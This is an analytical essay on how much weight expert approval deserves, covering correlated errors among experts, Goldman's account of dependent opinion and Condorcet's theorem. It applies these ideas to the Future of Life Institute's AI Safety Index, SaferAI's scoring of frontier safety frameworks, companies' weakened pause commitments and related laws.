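An outsider who knows only a panel's overall approval rate can calculate a cruder upper limit on the posterior probability, which is the prior probability divided by that rate. In the workshops on MAS-AI, the hospital framework, 109 of 114 topic ratings passed. If a panel approved safety frameworks at that rate, its approval could raise a probability of 25 per cent to at most 26 per cent.

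### When experts share their errors

Seven experts who have all read the same mistaken report on model security may approve a framework for the same bad reason. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of sources with correlated errors provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent sources. That smaller number is the effective number of experts.

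The simplest case takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of k independent estimates has an error variance of σ² / k. Setting the two equal gives

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, the experts' errors are uncorrelated and k equals n. When ρ is 1, all the experts make the same error, so k is 1. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, k approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows but never exceeds it.

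| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.96 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.99 |
| Limit for a very large panel | none | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

A panel of 272, the size of one Delphi study of AI risks, would count as about ten independent experts if the correlation between their errors were only 0.1. Recruiting thousands more would add almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler called these upper bounds on the equivalent number of independent experts "remarkably low". Others found the result odd enough to need explaining, and *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) set out to give the intuition behind it.

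With a correlation of 0.5, the seven experts in the example count as 1.75 independent experts. Raising the likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the power 1.75 gives about 2, so the probability that the framework works is about 40 per cent instead of 85.

Using the effective number in this way is an approximation, because the formula applies to averages of numerical estimates and the panel casts yes-or-no votes. The exact answer depends on how the experts come to share their errors. In one simple model, the seven experts are equally likely to all repeat one shared opinion or to judge separately. The correlation between any two votes is again 0.5, and unanimous approval brings the probability to 42 per cent, close to the approximation.

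In the same model, once a panel passes a certain size, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by a large majority with a few dissenters. If fifty experts all approve, the probability that the framework is sound is only about 33 per cent, the same as after a single approval. Fifty people judging separately would almost certainly have included someone who said no, even about a sound framework, so the lack of dissent is a sign that they were repeating one another.

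### Where the correlation comes from

In *A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion*, a World Bank review of expert judgement in risk analysis, Ouchi (2004) attributes dependence among experts to working in the same field or sharing similar training and techniques. This is a problem for AI safety because the field is small, and an organiser looking for people qualified to judge a frontier safety framework will find many of them through the same few institutions.

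Experts' judgments can also depend on one another because they rely on the same material. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) treats shared information as a source of dependence in its own right. Kim and colleagues' six experts, for example, all judged the assurance procedure from the same short presentation. If a presentation leaves out a weakness, everyone in the audience is likely to miss it, whatever their backgrounds. The same is true of a panel that reads one set of briefing documents, and adding members would not help.

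Self-selection is harder to see. People who think safety frameworks are pointless will mostly decline to spend a week grading them, and an organiser may not think to invite them. Those who accept then share the assumption that frameworks are worthwhile, which nobody has asked them to assess.

Finally, experts may see one another's answers. Delphi studies share the answers on purpose, and organisers typically continue until the spread of opinion has narrowed. The later answers are better informed but no longer independent. Anonymity protects members from dominant personalities, though it does not stop them moving towards the majority. Ouchi reports that in face-to-face groups, less confident members tend to hold back and the group tends to hurry to a conclusion. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) reports that members of Norwegian and Swedish expert commissions sometimes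 feel pushed to agree because a unanimous report carries more weight with the public.

We cannot tell how large ρ is from the votes alone, because close agreement could come from shared error, as with Cronbach and Meehl's judges. Nobody has compared votes on safety frameworks with what turned out to be true, so any value of ρ is a guess. Zero is the least plausible guess, but people assume it when they treat each extra signature as independent evidence.

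### What an outsider can go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone with no training in a subject could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence that such a person might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including the appraisals implied by degrees and other credentials
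- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

An outsider cannot assess most of the arguments. But they can notice when one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, which Goldman accepts as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He warns that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies could have chosen to pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, when 95 per cent of company-sponsored reports reach conclusions that are not unfavourable, one more such report is weak evidence in a drug's favour. Goldman worries more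 about a bias that a whole field shares, for example when researchers overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. An outsider who asks other experts in the field for a second opinion will then encounter the same bias.

Agreement and credentials both rest on the opinions of other experts, and here Goldman makes his best-known argument. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the guru and Y a disciple, both of whom accept a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is

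[P(X accepts | H) / P(X accepts | not H)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, H) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, not H)]

If a disciple always follows the guru, both terms of the second fraction equal 1, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence to the guru's opinion. Goldman shows that the same is true of a disciple who follows the guru 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, if that percentage is the same whether H is true or false. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could achieve this by running a separate experiment, or by carefully checking X's reasons for faults.

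### Can a follower's opinion count?

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, holds that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. According to Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, his objection is that Goldman treats the outsider's probabilities as fixed, although learning who follows an expert can change them. In Coady's example, people who repeat a weather forecaster's prediction may know nothing about weather but have a good idea of which forecasters have been right before, so their agreement is a reason to trust that forecaster.

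Jennifer Lackey, who published a critique of the same principle in 2013, distinguishes followers who use their own judgement from those who only repeat what others say. In a case that Barnett builds to discuss her view, a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. His agreement provides some evidence if he checks the answer first, but none if he only repeats it, which Lackey attributes to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth. She also argues that an opinion still counts as evidence when it is only partly dependent. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with two specialists who both rely on a newly published book. Each uses their own expertise in deciding to believe it, so hearing from both gives an outsider more evidence than hearing from one.

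Barnett reconciles most of these intuitions by asking whether an observer could have predicted the agreement in advance. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad has a 50 per cent chance of catching any mistake she makes and never rejects a correct answer. Their agreement is not certain in advance, and it is twice as likely if Beth is right as if she is wrong, so it raises confidence in her answer from 83 to 91 per cent. If Chad copies Beth blindly, their agreement is certain from the start and adds no evidence.

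Coady's followers fit this account too. They show that they think well of the forecaster, which an outsider could learn without hearing them repeat the forecast. The same may be true of people who endorse a safety framework. If a respected biosecurity specialist approves it and five colleagues sign because they trust the specialist, their signatures are evidence about the specialist. An outsider who already knew the specialist's reputation learns very little from the signatures.

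On this account, people's judgements can also be dependent when nobody copies anybody. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people determine the sex of a chick with one method, which is right 90 per cent of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Even if they discovered the method separately and never met, their unanimous verdict deserves only 90 per cent confidence, the same as a single user's verdict. Reviewers who all grade frameworks against the same checklist are in much the same position, except that they can misapply it. Extra reviewers therefore help to catch mistakes in applying the checklist, but they do not help with anything missing from it.

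Finnur Dellsén tried to prove in 2020 that, other things being equal, agreement is more reliable among experts who decide more autonomously. Wright shows that the proof depends on assuming that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If the two groups were instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, agreement would be more reliable among the dependent experts.

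Wright still values independence, but for a different reason. A group that brings more critical viewpoints to a hypothesis is less likely to accept it in error. Ten identical experts deciding separately would be like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. But a virologist and a computer security specialist who talk to each other may find a flaw that neither would have found alone. Talking makes their votes more alike but also more accurate, so organisers should not try to minimise all correlation, because only correlation between errors reduces the effective number of experts.

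### Condorcet's theorem and majority votes

People often defend large panels with a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group voting on a question with one right answer out of two. If each voter has the same chance p of being right, p is more than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters n, the chance is

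Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. When p is 0.6, a majority of seven is right 71 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time.

As in the calculation with seven experts, the votes must be independent once the right answer is fixed. If all the voters read the same misleading file, a larger group is more likely to reach the conclusion the file suggests.

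A failure of the competence condition can be harder to notice, because experts can be right more than half the time overall and still be usually wrong about failing frameworks. The experts in the worked example are right 52.5 per cent of the time, but they approve 60 per cent of failing frameworks, so each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right about one. The theorem then implies that adding experts makes the majority more likely to be wrong about a failing framework. Even with perfectly independent votes, a majority of seven would approve a failing framework 71 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so about 98 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 would also approve practically every working framework, so its verdict would provide almost no evidence of whether a framework works.

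The number of approving votes would still be highly informative. Of 101 independent experts, about 91 would approve a working framework and about 61 a failing one, so an outsider who saw the tally could easily tell which kind it was. A report that gives only the majority's verdict, or only whether a pass mark was reached, leaves out that information.

### Why one objection can outweigh several approvals

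In the worked example, experts refuse 10 per cent of working frameworks and 40 per cent of failing ones, so a refusal is evidence of 4 to 1 against the framework, while an approval is evidence of only 1.5 to 1 in favour. It would take at least four independent approvals to outweigh one refusal. If six of the seven experts approve and one refuses, the probability that the framework works is about 49 per cent, compared with 85 per cent if all seven approve.

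The asymmetry arises because reviewers are lenient. When they approve most of what they see, a refusal is less expected than an approval under either hypothesis, and it better distinguishes between the hypotheses. If a reviewer refused nearly everything, an approval would be more informative.

Another reason to take objections seriously is that they are usually about something specific. Suppose a reviewer says that a company's policy doesn't require testing of models that only its own staff use. Anyone with a copy of the policy can check. If readers find the gap themselves, the reviewer's credentials, motives and independence no longer matter. In Goldman's terms, a reviewer who points to a specific passage can turn an esoteric matter, which only experts can judge, into an exoteric one, which outsiders can judge too.

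A reader can confirm an expert's general approval only by repeating the whole review, because "the framework is sound" means that it has no serious flaw. Otherwise the reader has to rely on the expert, and all the questions about bias and shared error remain open. An objection is also logically easier to establish than approval, since it requires refuting only one step in the argument that a framework keeps risk acceptable.

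Some objections are mistaken, trivial or self-interested. A rival company's consultant may exaggerate a gap, and another document may address a real one. Outsiders can identify many of these problems by checking the objections, so a panel that publishes its members' specific criticisms is more useful to them than one that publishes only an average grade.

### When approval is strong evidence

Expert approval can be strong evidence, and people rely on it when they follow a doctor's advice or board an aeroplane. In both cases, the experts, or the people who trained them, have had to face the results of earlier judgements. Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best source of evidence because using them does not require becoming an expert. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see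 whether the prediction was right. Someone who repeatedly passes such tests has earned trust on questions that outsiders cannot yet check, and can pass some of that trust on by training or vouching for others.

Feedback also helps the experts, who can correct the errors they learn about. Analysts can create some of it artificially. In Roger Cooke's method for combining expert judgements, which Ouchi describes, each expert estimates quantities whose true values the analysts can obtain. The analysts then give more weight to experts who estimate well, and none to those whose estimates fit the true values too poorly. Forecasting studies have begun to provide similar accuracy scores for AI, but skill at forecasting benchmark results may not carry over to judging a safety policy.

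Organisers also have some control over how independent reviewers are. They can have reviewers record their judgements before discussing them, give them different evidence to work from and recruit them from different disciplines. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, also calls for training procedures that produce relatively independent experts. Lowering the correlation between experts will usually increase their effective number more than enlarging the panel will. For a panel of seven, cutting ρ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the effective number of experts from 1.75 to 2.5. If ρ stayed at 0.5, no number of additional members could achieve that.

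The third requirement is that the experts have a real chance of refusing to endorse a framework. Suppose stricter reviewers approve 60 per cent of working frameworks and only 10 per cent of failing ones. They reject many sound frameworks, which is a drawback, but their approval has a likelihood ratio of 6. One approval raises the probability that a framework works from the prior of 25 per cent to 67 per cent. Two independent approvals raise it to 92 per cent, a higher probability than seven approvals from the lenient experts could give.

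The refusals also have to become public. Suppose a company privately shows its framework to three of the lenient experts and announces only the favourable opinions. It has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable opinion if the framework is failing, and a nearly 100 per cent chance if it works. An outsider who knows the company did this and hears that "an independent expert has approved the framework" should raise their probability that the framework works from 25 per cent to about 26.

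## Panels that grade companies' safety frameworks

A company that commissions its own reviews can choose to publish only the favourable ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) avoids this problem because the institute chooses the companies and publishes a grade for each one. Its panel was also strict, giving no company an overall grade above C+ in the Summer 2026 edition. Praise from such a panel could be more informative than approval from reviewers who pass nearly everything, though how informative depends on what the panel was able to see.

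### How the index produces a grade

The summer edition is the institute's fourth and covers nine companies. Five are American or American-owned (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one, Mistral, is French. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own publications, but also from news reports and public safety benchmarks. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. The staff then arranged the evidence into grading sheets for six domains, one of which is safety frameworks.

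Seven reviewers worked from these sheets. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth campaign for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise, using letters from A+ (worth 4.3 points) down to F (0). The institute described what each letter meant but set no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided which ones mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It kept the individual grades confidential.

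| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks grade | Published framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

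The overall letters appear to come from rounding each score down to the nearest grade point, which makes some small differences look large. xAI failed with 0.65, but 0.7 would have earned a D-. Raising its grade in one of the six domains by a single step, such as from D to D+, would have been about enough. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute gives it a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the accompanying text.

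### Grading a framework that does not exist

In the safety frameworks domain, the sheets set the companies' policies side by side under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Under "audit", for example, a reviewer could read that Anthropic will commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and that the staff found no audit function in Google DeepMind's framework or Meta's. The grades are defined by what the framework contains, not by how the company behaves. An A means a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds and strong accountability, a C means a basic one that lacks clear thresholds or governance detail, and an F means no credible framework.

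The panel graded all nine companies on their frameworks, although four have not published one. In place of a policy, the staff listed general safety pledges that the companies had signed, with a note that these were "just for reference". DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, which the institute attributes partly to their dedicated safety teams.

Those two grades don't measure the quality of a framework. They are only one step below xAI's D, although xAI has published a framework with numerical thresholds for some risks. Someone who saw only the letters would assume that all three companies had similar documents. "Not applicable" would have been clearer, but it would have let companies avoid a bad grade by publishing nothing.

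The index also allows a rough check on whether better frameworks go with better results, because it grades companies on current harms, a domain that covers safety benchmark scores and reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework, each got a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI, which had frameworks, got a D- and an F. This is thin evidence against frameworks, because frameworks address catastrophic risks, whereas the harms domain deals largely with problems such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. Companies with more users will also tend to have more reported incidents. The results do suggest that the framework grade doesn't summarize a company's safety record.

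### What the averages hide

The institute publishes only average grades, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. Three reviewers who each give a company a C produce an average of 2.0, but so do three who give it an A, a C and an F, since (4.0 + 2.0 + 0) / 3 = 2.0. In the second case, the reviewers hardly agreed, and another panel could easily have reached a different grade. The institute's account of its method also leaves out how many people graded each domain.

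Individual reviewers' grades matter most when companies' averages are close. If three reviewers graded the frameworks and their grades for each company had a standard deviation of one full letter, the standard error of each average would be 1.0 / √3, or about 0.58 points. That is more than the 0.4 points between Anthropic's B- and OpenAI's C+. The ranking could still be sound, because a severe reviewer would probably mark both companies down, leaving the difference between them unchanged. With the individual grades, anyone could check whether every reviewer put Anthropic ahead or whether its lead came from one reviewer's high grade.

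The reviewers did not all grade the same domains, so differences in how strictly they grade can skew comparisons between domains. The institute reports that the industry's weakest domain is existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. That may well be true, but part of the gap between existential safety and the other domains could come from stricter graders.

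Even the full set of grades would not explain every disagreement. Two reviewers could accept the same facts and still differ because one cares most about numerical thresholds and the other about independent oversight. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency. In its published comments, reviewers disagreed about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, with some finding little to evaluate and others pointing out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Confidentiality may have made the reviewers franker, but the institute could have kept most of that benefit by publishing the grades without names.

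The institute acknowledges that it had no independent way to check companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Since companies control what they disclose, an entry with little information on a grading sheet could mean that a company's practices are poor or just that it disclosed little about them. For example, the reviewers could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

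Safety frameworks consist largely of stated commitments, so one of the index's own findings is a serious problem for its framework grades. The institute concludes that leaders' reassuring public statements diverge from company conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. If this makes them harsher than other experts would be, their low grades are weaker evidence than they appear, but their praise is stronger evidence. The indicators may also favor companies that share the institute's views. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October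 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, though a company could be very careful about safety and still disagree with that statement.

### Sixty-five criteria and a median of 18 per cent

SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, used a more mechanical method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework sets a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company will accept, for each kind of risk. A company could express this as a number of deaths or a scenario it will not allow. Scores on each criterion run from 0 per cent, if the framework does not mention the matter, to 100 per cent.

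One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably removed some careless errors, but it also left the study without a measure of how closely two people scoring separately would have agreed. The study's scores are much easier to check than the index's because the team published a quotation and its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

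Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could do much better within current constraints, since at least one of them has already made each commitment.

Writing such a document is feasible, but for 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies with the most capable models. The researchers acknowledge that these other companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. They also suggest that closing the gap could improve safety substantially, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but they do not test that assumption.

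The researchers say they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A company gets credit for defining a threshold for dangerous capabilities even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it, and for promising an outside audit even if it chooses an auditor with little expertise or independence. The scores therefore show which parts of a risk management system a document includes. The wording of the scale suggests more, because a score of 90 per cent means that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", but the researchers read only the frameworks and did not see how companies implemented them.

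An earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposed that graders answer a harder question. When it was written, only four companies had published frameworks. It proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Graders would judge how likely a framework was to keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it ("credibility") and how likely the company was to adhere to it ("compliance").

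Alaga and his co-authors did not want graders to judge a framework's credibility by comparing it with current best practice, because they thought the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify its safety. They suggested applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies or audits, though only auditors would have access to confidential information and key staff. They did not grade any real companies, and they warned that many of their criteria were hard to measure objectively and might produce inconsistent scores.

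SaferAI's checklist makes the task easier by moving away from that question. Two readers can usually agree on whether a policy names a risk officer, but a company could have a risk officer and still be dangerous. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to also do well on a broader rubric such as this one. They did not test this, but a separate panel could by applying the rubric to the same 12 documents.

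### Two rankings that mostly agree

Five companies' frameworks appear in both the index and the SaferAI study. The study dates from December 2025, and its authors later added notes on events in early 2026 without rescoring the companies. The index came out in July 2026, after three of the five companies had revised their frameworks.

| Company | SaferAI score | Document SaferAI scored | Index grade for frameworks | Document the index's reviewers graded |
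|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Version 2.2, May 2025 | B- | Version 3.2, April 2026, and a separate compliance framework |
| OpenAI | 33% | Version 2, April 2025 | C+ | The same |
| Meta | 21% | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | C- | The same policy and its successor of April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Version 3.0, 2025 | C | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| xAI | 16% | August 2025 | D | The same |

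The two rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which are one percentage point apart in one ranking and one grade step apart in the other. Unrelated rankings would match at least this closely only about 4 per cent of the time (in 5 of the 120 possible orders), so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

A shared source explains the agreement much better. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI, and its staff drew on evidence that SaferAI had supplied. The panel did its own scoring, so the agreement is some evidence that the companies' order doesn't depend heavily on who applies the criteria, but it is hardly any evidence that the criteria are the right ones. The agreement would have meant much more if the two groups had designed their criteria and collected their evidence separately.

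Stelling and colleagues noticed that the institute's previous edition also put Google DeepMind above Meta. They attribute the difference to their narrower focus on what the frameworks commit companies to do, since the index also covers research and other publications. This explanation works for the overall grades but less well for the safety frameworks domain, where the institute's reviewers were also mainly grading frameworks. The difference there might come from the newer versions or from the weights each reviewer chose.

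The agreement about Anthropic is also hard to interpret, because the company removed a central commitment between the two versions of its framework. The framework may have been the best of the five both before and after the change, or both methods may mostly reward features that survived the revision, such as length, detail and named roles.

Comparing the two studies also reveals a probable error in the evidence the panel read. The institute's staff described Anthropic's promise of a roughly annual outside review as "a positive change from previous commitments", but Stelling and colleagues quote almost the same promise from the May 2025 version. The remark may not have affected the grade, but it was given to every reviewer who graded that domain, so averaging their grades could not have removed any influence it had.

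### Promises that companies can rewrite

The removed commitment, made in 2023, was that Anthropic would pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for more capable models. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, the company dropped the promise to do this regardless of what competitors did. It now commits to delay as needed only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that strong measures by one company alone could be counterproductive.

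The Future of Life Institute found similar retreats at three other companies. In its first framework, Google DeepMind stated that it "would put on hold" development or deployment in certain circumstances. In the second version, it wrote that a response plan "may involve" this, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it kept a conditional promise to halt development of models that reach its most dangerous level. Meta's April 2026 framework replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its highest risk level.

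Reviewers called this moving the goalposts, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest framework grade of the nine companies, and its overall grade was C+, unchanged from the previous edition. A framework can lose an important commitment and still be better than its rivals, but a reader who saw only the letter grade would not know about the change.

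A panel's grade applies to one version of a framework, which the company can later revise. Pause commitments are especially vulnerable to revision because they don't constrain a company until it has a valuable model to hold back, which is also when it has the strongest reason to change the text. Stelling and colleagues report a case at xAI that fits this pattern. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which its Grok 4 model exceeded in tests of cyber-attack skills. The final framework, published in August 2025, did not include those thresholds. The researchers do not show that Grok 4's results led xAI to remove them.

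Graders could allow for this by examining who can amend a framework and how often the company has weakened it before. Four of the five companies in the index with published frameworks have now weakened a pause commitment, and this record is probably a better guide than wording to whether the next commitment will last.

Companies may also have good reasons for revising a framework. They learn which tests work, and a rule they wrote in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for its change, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they loosened their language in 2025. Perhaps no company would ever have paused alone while its competitors carried on. If so, the new policies describe the companies' likely behaviour more accurately than the older ones did, although a panel would have given the older ones better grades. But Russell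 said, in a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the index, that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

### Frameworks with legal force

Companies first published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the European Union and several American states have since passed laws that give them legal weight. The Future of Life Institute lists California, New York and Illinois among those states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, the AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing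 a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Among other things, signatories must set measurable limits on acceptable risk and assign responsibility for staying within them.

Under the Californian approach, companies largely write the rules they must follow, so a company worried about fines can either behave better or promise less. Panels reward precise commitments, but the prospect of a fine makes them riskier, so the two pressures may conflict. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises can create liability, but regard it as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

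The Californian and European rules both make revisions more visible. As the Future of Life Institute summarises them, SB 53 requires developers to publish material changes within 30 days and justify them, and the Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The Code's criteria also somewhat limit how far a signatory can weaken its framework. SB 53 mainly requires companies to describe their approach to each topic, and a company that amends its framework before acting may not have violated anything.

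Anthropic now has two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers incidents on the scale that the California law addresses, such as one that kills more than 50 people. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy covers the most extreme outcomes, including threats to human existence. The index's reviewers gave both documents a single grade, while SaferAI scored only the older policy.

A good grade does not show that a company is complying with the law. The institute gave its reviewers the relevant legal provisions as background, not as grading criteria, and the reviewers could not inspect the companies' conduct. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. An auditor could find out whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework, which neither the index nor the SaferAI study could do.

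### What grading does to companies

Messick's consequential aspect of validity covers the effects of using a score, and graders have a good case that their grades have useful effects. Alaga and colleagues argue that public grades reveal shortcomings, help regulators develop the skills they will need, and give companies that want to look responsible a reason to improve. They hope for a "race to the top". Stelling and colleagues add that comparing companies shows what is possible. For example, a company would find it hard to argue that appointing a risk officer is impractical when Anthropic already has one.

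Comparing frameworks also exposes gaps that are hard to notice in any one of them. In the SaferAI study, no company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Many of the criticisms are specific enough for outsiders to check without trusting the graders. For example, the institute's reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and anyone can check this in OpenAI's published framework.

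There is much less evidence that grades change how companies behave. To support the claim that companies often respond to public evaluation, Stelling and colleagues cite four works, none of which has AI in its title. Judging by their titles, two are about social responsibility and recruitment, and one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth, presumably cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents.

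The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said there was little or no interest at the start, but more than half of the companies now take part. Tegmark is not a neutral source, and a company can answer a questionnaire without becoming any safer. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond to the survey.

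Meta looks like a better example of success because it rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. But the Future of Life Institute mentions two other possible causes: approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and a change of leadership at Meta. Meta also removed its pause commitment in the new framework. All four companies that weakened their pause commitments did so after the first index appeared in November 2024. They might have weakened them further without the grades, but there is no ungraded group of similar companies to compare them with.

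Companies could also learn to write for the graders. Stelling and colleagues published suggestions for improving every score, which a company could use to make its process safer or just to make its document look better. They recognise that public assessment may encourage companies to make promises mainly for the sake of their reputation. They also disclose that SaferAI helped the third-placed company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42's score of 24 per cent may reflect good advice, familiarity with what SaferAI looks for, or both. Popham's example of teachers who built their portfolios to match the published scoring criteria shows how a score can rise without the work improving.

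Mistral had a different complaint. It told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Customers can then adapt the models and add their own safety controls. The objection has some force for indicators such as protecting safeguards from later modification, because a company has less control over a model it has given away. But it does not explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks, since a company that releases weights can still write a framework. Mistral had signed an international commitment in 2024 to publish one and had not done so.

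Researchers could use SaferAI's suggestions to measure the effect of grading. They could record which changes companies make to their frameworks over the next few years and check whether companies adopt the suggested changes more often than comparable changes that nobody suggested. A positive result would show that grading changes what companies write. Researchers would need audits with internal access or measurements of how the models behave to find out whether grading also changes what companies do.

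## Expert consensus on lists of AI risks

A company can follow its safety framework exactly and still miss a danger that nobody thought to include. Researchers compile risk taxonomies partly to prevent this. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combines dozens of earlier taxonomies, and in late 2025 members of its team asked 272 experts to rate the seriousness of the 24 kinds of risk on the combined list. Nobody asked the experts whether these were the right 24 risks, so their ratings don't show that they endorse the list.

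### How the MIT team built its taxonomy

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from published documents. They found 17,288 articles through searches and consultations, and screened 7,945 before their software indicated that the rest were unlikely to be relevant. They read 91 in full and kept 43 that proposed a general classification of AI risks. Later additions brought the collection to 65 documents, from which they extracted 1,612 risks. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (2026), has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

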